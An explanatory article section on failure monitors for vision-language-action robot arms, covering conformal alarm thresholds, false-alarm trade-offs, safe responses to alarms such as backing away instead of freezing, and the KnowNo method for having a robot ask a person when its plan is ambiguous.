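The first network rates the current scene for risk from 0 to 1. It learns from successful and failed runs, without anyone having to mark when a run went wrong. The target score stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. A second network takes the current scene and the proposed chunk of actions, predicts the first network's representation of the scene after the chunk, and rates that prediction in the same way, so it can raise an alarm before the arm is committed to the chunk.

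The researchers tested whether the second network used the commands by giving it chunks from other runs of the same task. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it detects and the share of successes it does not flag) fell from 76% to 67%.

Researchers calibrate the alarm thresholds on successful runs they have set aside. Conformal prediction can set a threshold that changes during a run, so that a new successful run has, for example, a 90% chance of staying below it throughout. *SAFE* also uses this kind of threshold. Because the threshold depends only on successful runs, it limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. As with other conformal bounds, the limit on false alarms may not hold for a new task.

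The monitor of Liu, Qing and colleagues has a threshold for each score and raises an alarm if either score crosses. If each threshold permits false alarms in 15% of successful runs, the two together can produce them in up to 30%. The following rates for simulated tasks come from the study's published averages by simple arithmetic, and cover threshold settings from 5% to 25%:

| Model and tasks | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average point of the alarm in detected failures |
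|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, long LIBERO tasks | 81% | 27% | 17% of the way through |
| π0, long LIBERO tasks | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin tasks | 86% | 29% | 20% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin tasks | 66% | 11% | 39% |

An early alarm is useful only if it rarely goes off during successful runs. A competing method called Diff-DAgger gave its first alarm, on average, 16% of the way through the failed π0 runs, but by the same calculation it also raised an alarm in about 93% of the successful ones.

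The last column overstates how much warning the robot gets. A failed run in simulation usually continues until a time limit, such as the 26 seconds in the LIBERO-Recover tests. An alarm 17% of the way through would then come after 4.4 seconds, with over 20 seconds left, but the object might already be on the floor. The robot's useful warning is the time between the alarm and the mistake. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its monitor's alarms with the moments at which failures began and found that the two were close together. An alarm at that point often comes too late to prevent the first mistake, though it may prevent a second.

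The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails. OpenVLA failed in 46% of its runs in this test, so about seven in ten alarms were correct. If a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates were used on a robot that succeeds 97% of the time, it would catch two or three failures in 100 runs and raise about 26 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms would then be false, and the people responding would probably begin to ignore them, so a more reliable robot needs a monitor with a much lower false-alarm rate.

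Liu, Qing and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot and measured its balanced accuracy at 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The monitor recorded its alarms but did not stop the arm, so these tests do not show whether it would have prevented damage.

Park and colleagues also tested their monitor on a real arm. Like *SAFE*, it reads the VLA model's internal state, but it learns to find the most suspicious moments in a failed run instead of treating the whole run as faulty. On tasks not included in its training, it reached a balanced accuracy of 91% with cubes and 97% with kitchen objects, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of *SAFE*.

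Such rankings depend heavily on the test. On OpenVLA's long LIBERO tasks, Park and colleagues measured 82% for that version of *SAFE* on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, while Liu, Qing and colleagues measured 69%. The two teams divided the tasks and set the thresholds differently, so a developer would need to test any monitor on the robot's own tasks.

A monitor's speed also matters, because the arm can keep moving while the monitor runs. Park and colleagues' monitor takes about a millisecond per step. They also tried a general-purpose vision-language model as a monitor, but it took 2.3 seconds, long enough for the arm to execute 46 commands. Liu, Qing and colleagues' scene-rating network takes 10 milliseconds, and their prediction network adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the VLA model takes.

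Different signals detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that reliably detects erratic and possibly dangerous motion with one that can warn before the motion becomes erratic. Its tests included six tasks on real robots.

### When an arm should not freeze

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. Lyu and colleagues pause the arm when the VLA model's internal state is too far from its usual range. Pausing is usually safer for an arm bolted in place than for a humanoid or a car.

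But holding still can also cause harm. If an arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, freezing can keep up the pressure, so the arm needs to back away or let go. A poorly gripped glass bottle may slip while the arm waits. An arm that stops while tilting a kettle keeps pouring, and one that stops over a lit stove may leave a pot to burn. An arm that stops in the path of a conveyor or a second arm may get hit. The safe response depends on what the arm is holding and touching, so engineers have to plan it for each stage of the task.

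Zollo and Zemel describe a simulated run in which a gentler response would have helped. The robot gripped a wine bottle awkwardly, and its confidence fell as it began to set the bottle on the rack. It continued and did not place the bottle securely. Zollo and Zemel suggest the robot could have put the bottle back on the table instead. In another run, confidence dropped before the gripper reached the bottle, which it then knocked over. Stopping when confidence dropped would have been easy, because the arm was not yet holding anything. But a rule that stopped the arm at such drops would also have stopped at least one run that succeeded.

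Some problems do not require a stop. Software by Yu and colleagues compares the movement visible in the camera images with the movement measured at the arm's joints. If part of the image is faulty, the software tries to restore it and checks the resulting commands before the arm executes them. In simulation, placing a fixed pattern over part of the image cut π0's success from 93% to 49%, and the software brought it back to 90%. With delayed images, the software raised success from 76% to 86%. When the camera kept sending the same old frame, the software could not recover the missing information, so it suppressed the arm's motion, and did so in time in every trial.

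Backing up helps mainly when the failure hasn't changed the scene, such as when a grasp misses and moves nothing. The robot can then open its gripper, lift its hand, take a new image and try again. It also needs to detect the miss, which it can do simply by checking whether its fingers closed completely, since that usually means nothing is between them.

### Asking a person before moving

Some mistakes are easier to prevent before the arm moves. Someone may tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask which bowl the person means.

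In KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's next step and a separate controller moves the arm. The language model lists four possible steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each. Before using the robot, engineers collect 400 example situations, mark the correct option in each, and record the model's confidence in that option. Conformal prediction turns these records into a threshold. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option at or above the threshold. It acts if only one remains and asks for help otherwise.

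Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the person means the plastic bowl:

| Confidence in the plastic bowl | Confidence in the metal bowl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.05 | The robot takes the plastic bowl |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | The robot asks |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | The robot takes the metal bowl |

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which the robot is confidently wrong and does not ask. The method cannot rule this out, but it limits how often the correct option falls below the threshold. If the engineers choose a target of 85%, the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks, provided the new situations resemble the examples, the person answers correctly and the arm carries out the step. For plans with several steps, the method uses the model's lowest confidence in any correct step of each example, so that the target applies to the whole plan.

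The guarantee does not require a well-calibrated language model. If the model often gives the correct option a confidence of only 0.05, the threshold falls to about 0.05, so more options remain and the robot asks more questions. Poor confidence estimates therefore take more of people's time but don't make the robot less reliable. In tests on simulated and real robots, Ren and colleagues reached their chosen success rates with 10 to 24% less human help than comparison methods needed.

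However, KnowNo counts every mistake equally, even though putting a metal bowl in a microwave can start a fire. A target of 85% is far too low for such a choice. Raising it to 99% would take more than the 400 examples, for the same reason that the chair-avoiding robot needed at least 459 rooms, and the robot would ask questions much more often. It would make more sense to require the robot to ask before any step that could do serious damage, however confident the model is.

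The method also depends on the robot having time to wait. Before the arm has picked anything up, asking a question delays the task by only a few seconds. During a movement, the arm can execute 40 more commands in the two seconds a person might take to answer. To ask for help at that stage, the robot must first reach a position it can safely hold, such as with the bottle back on the table.
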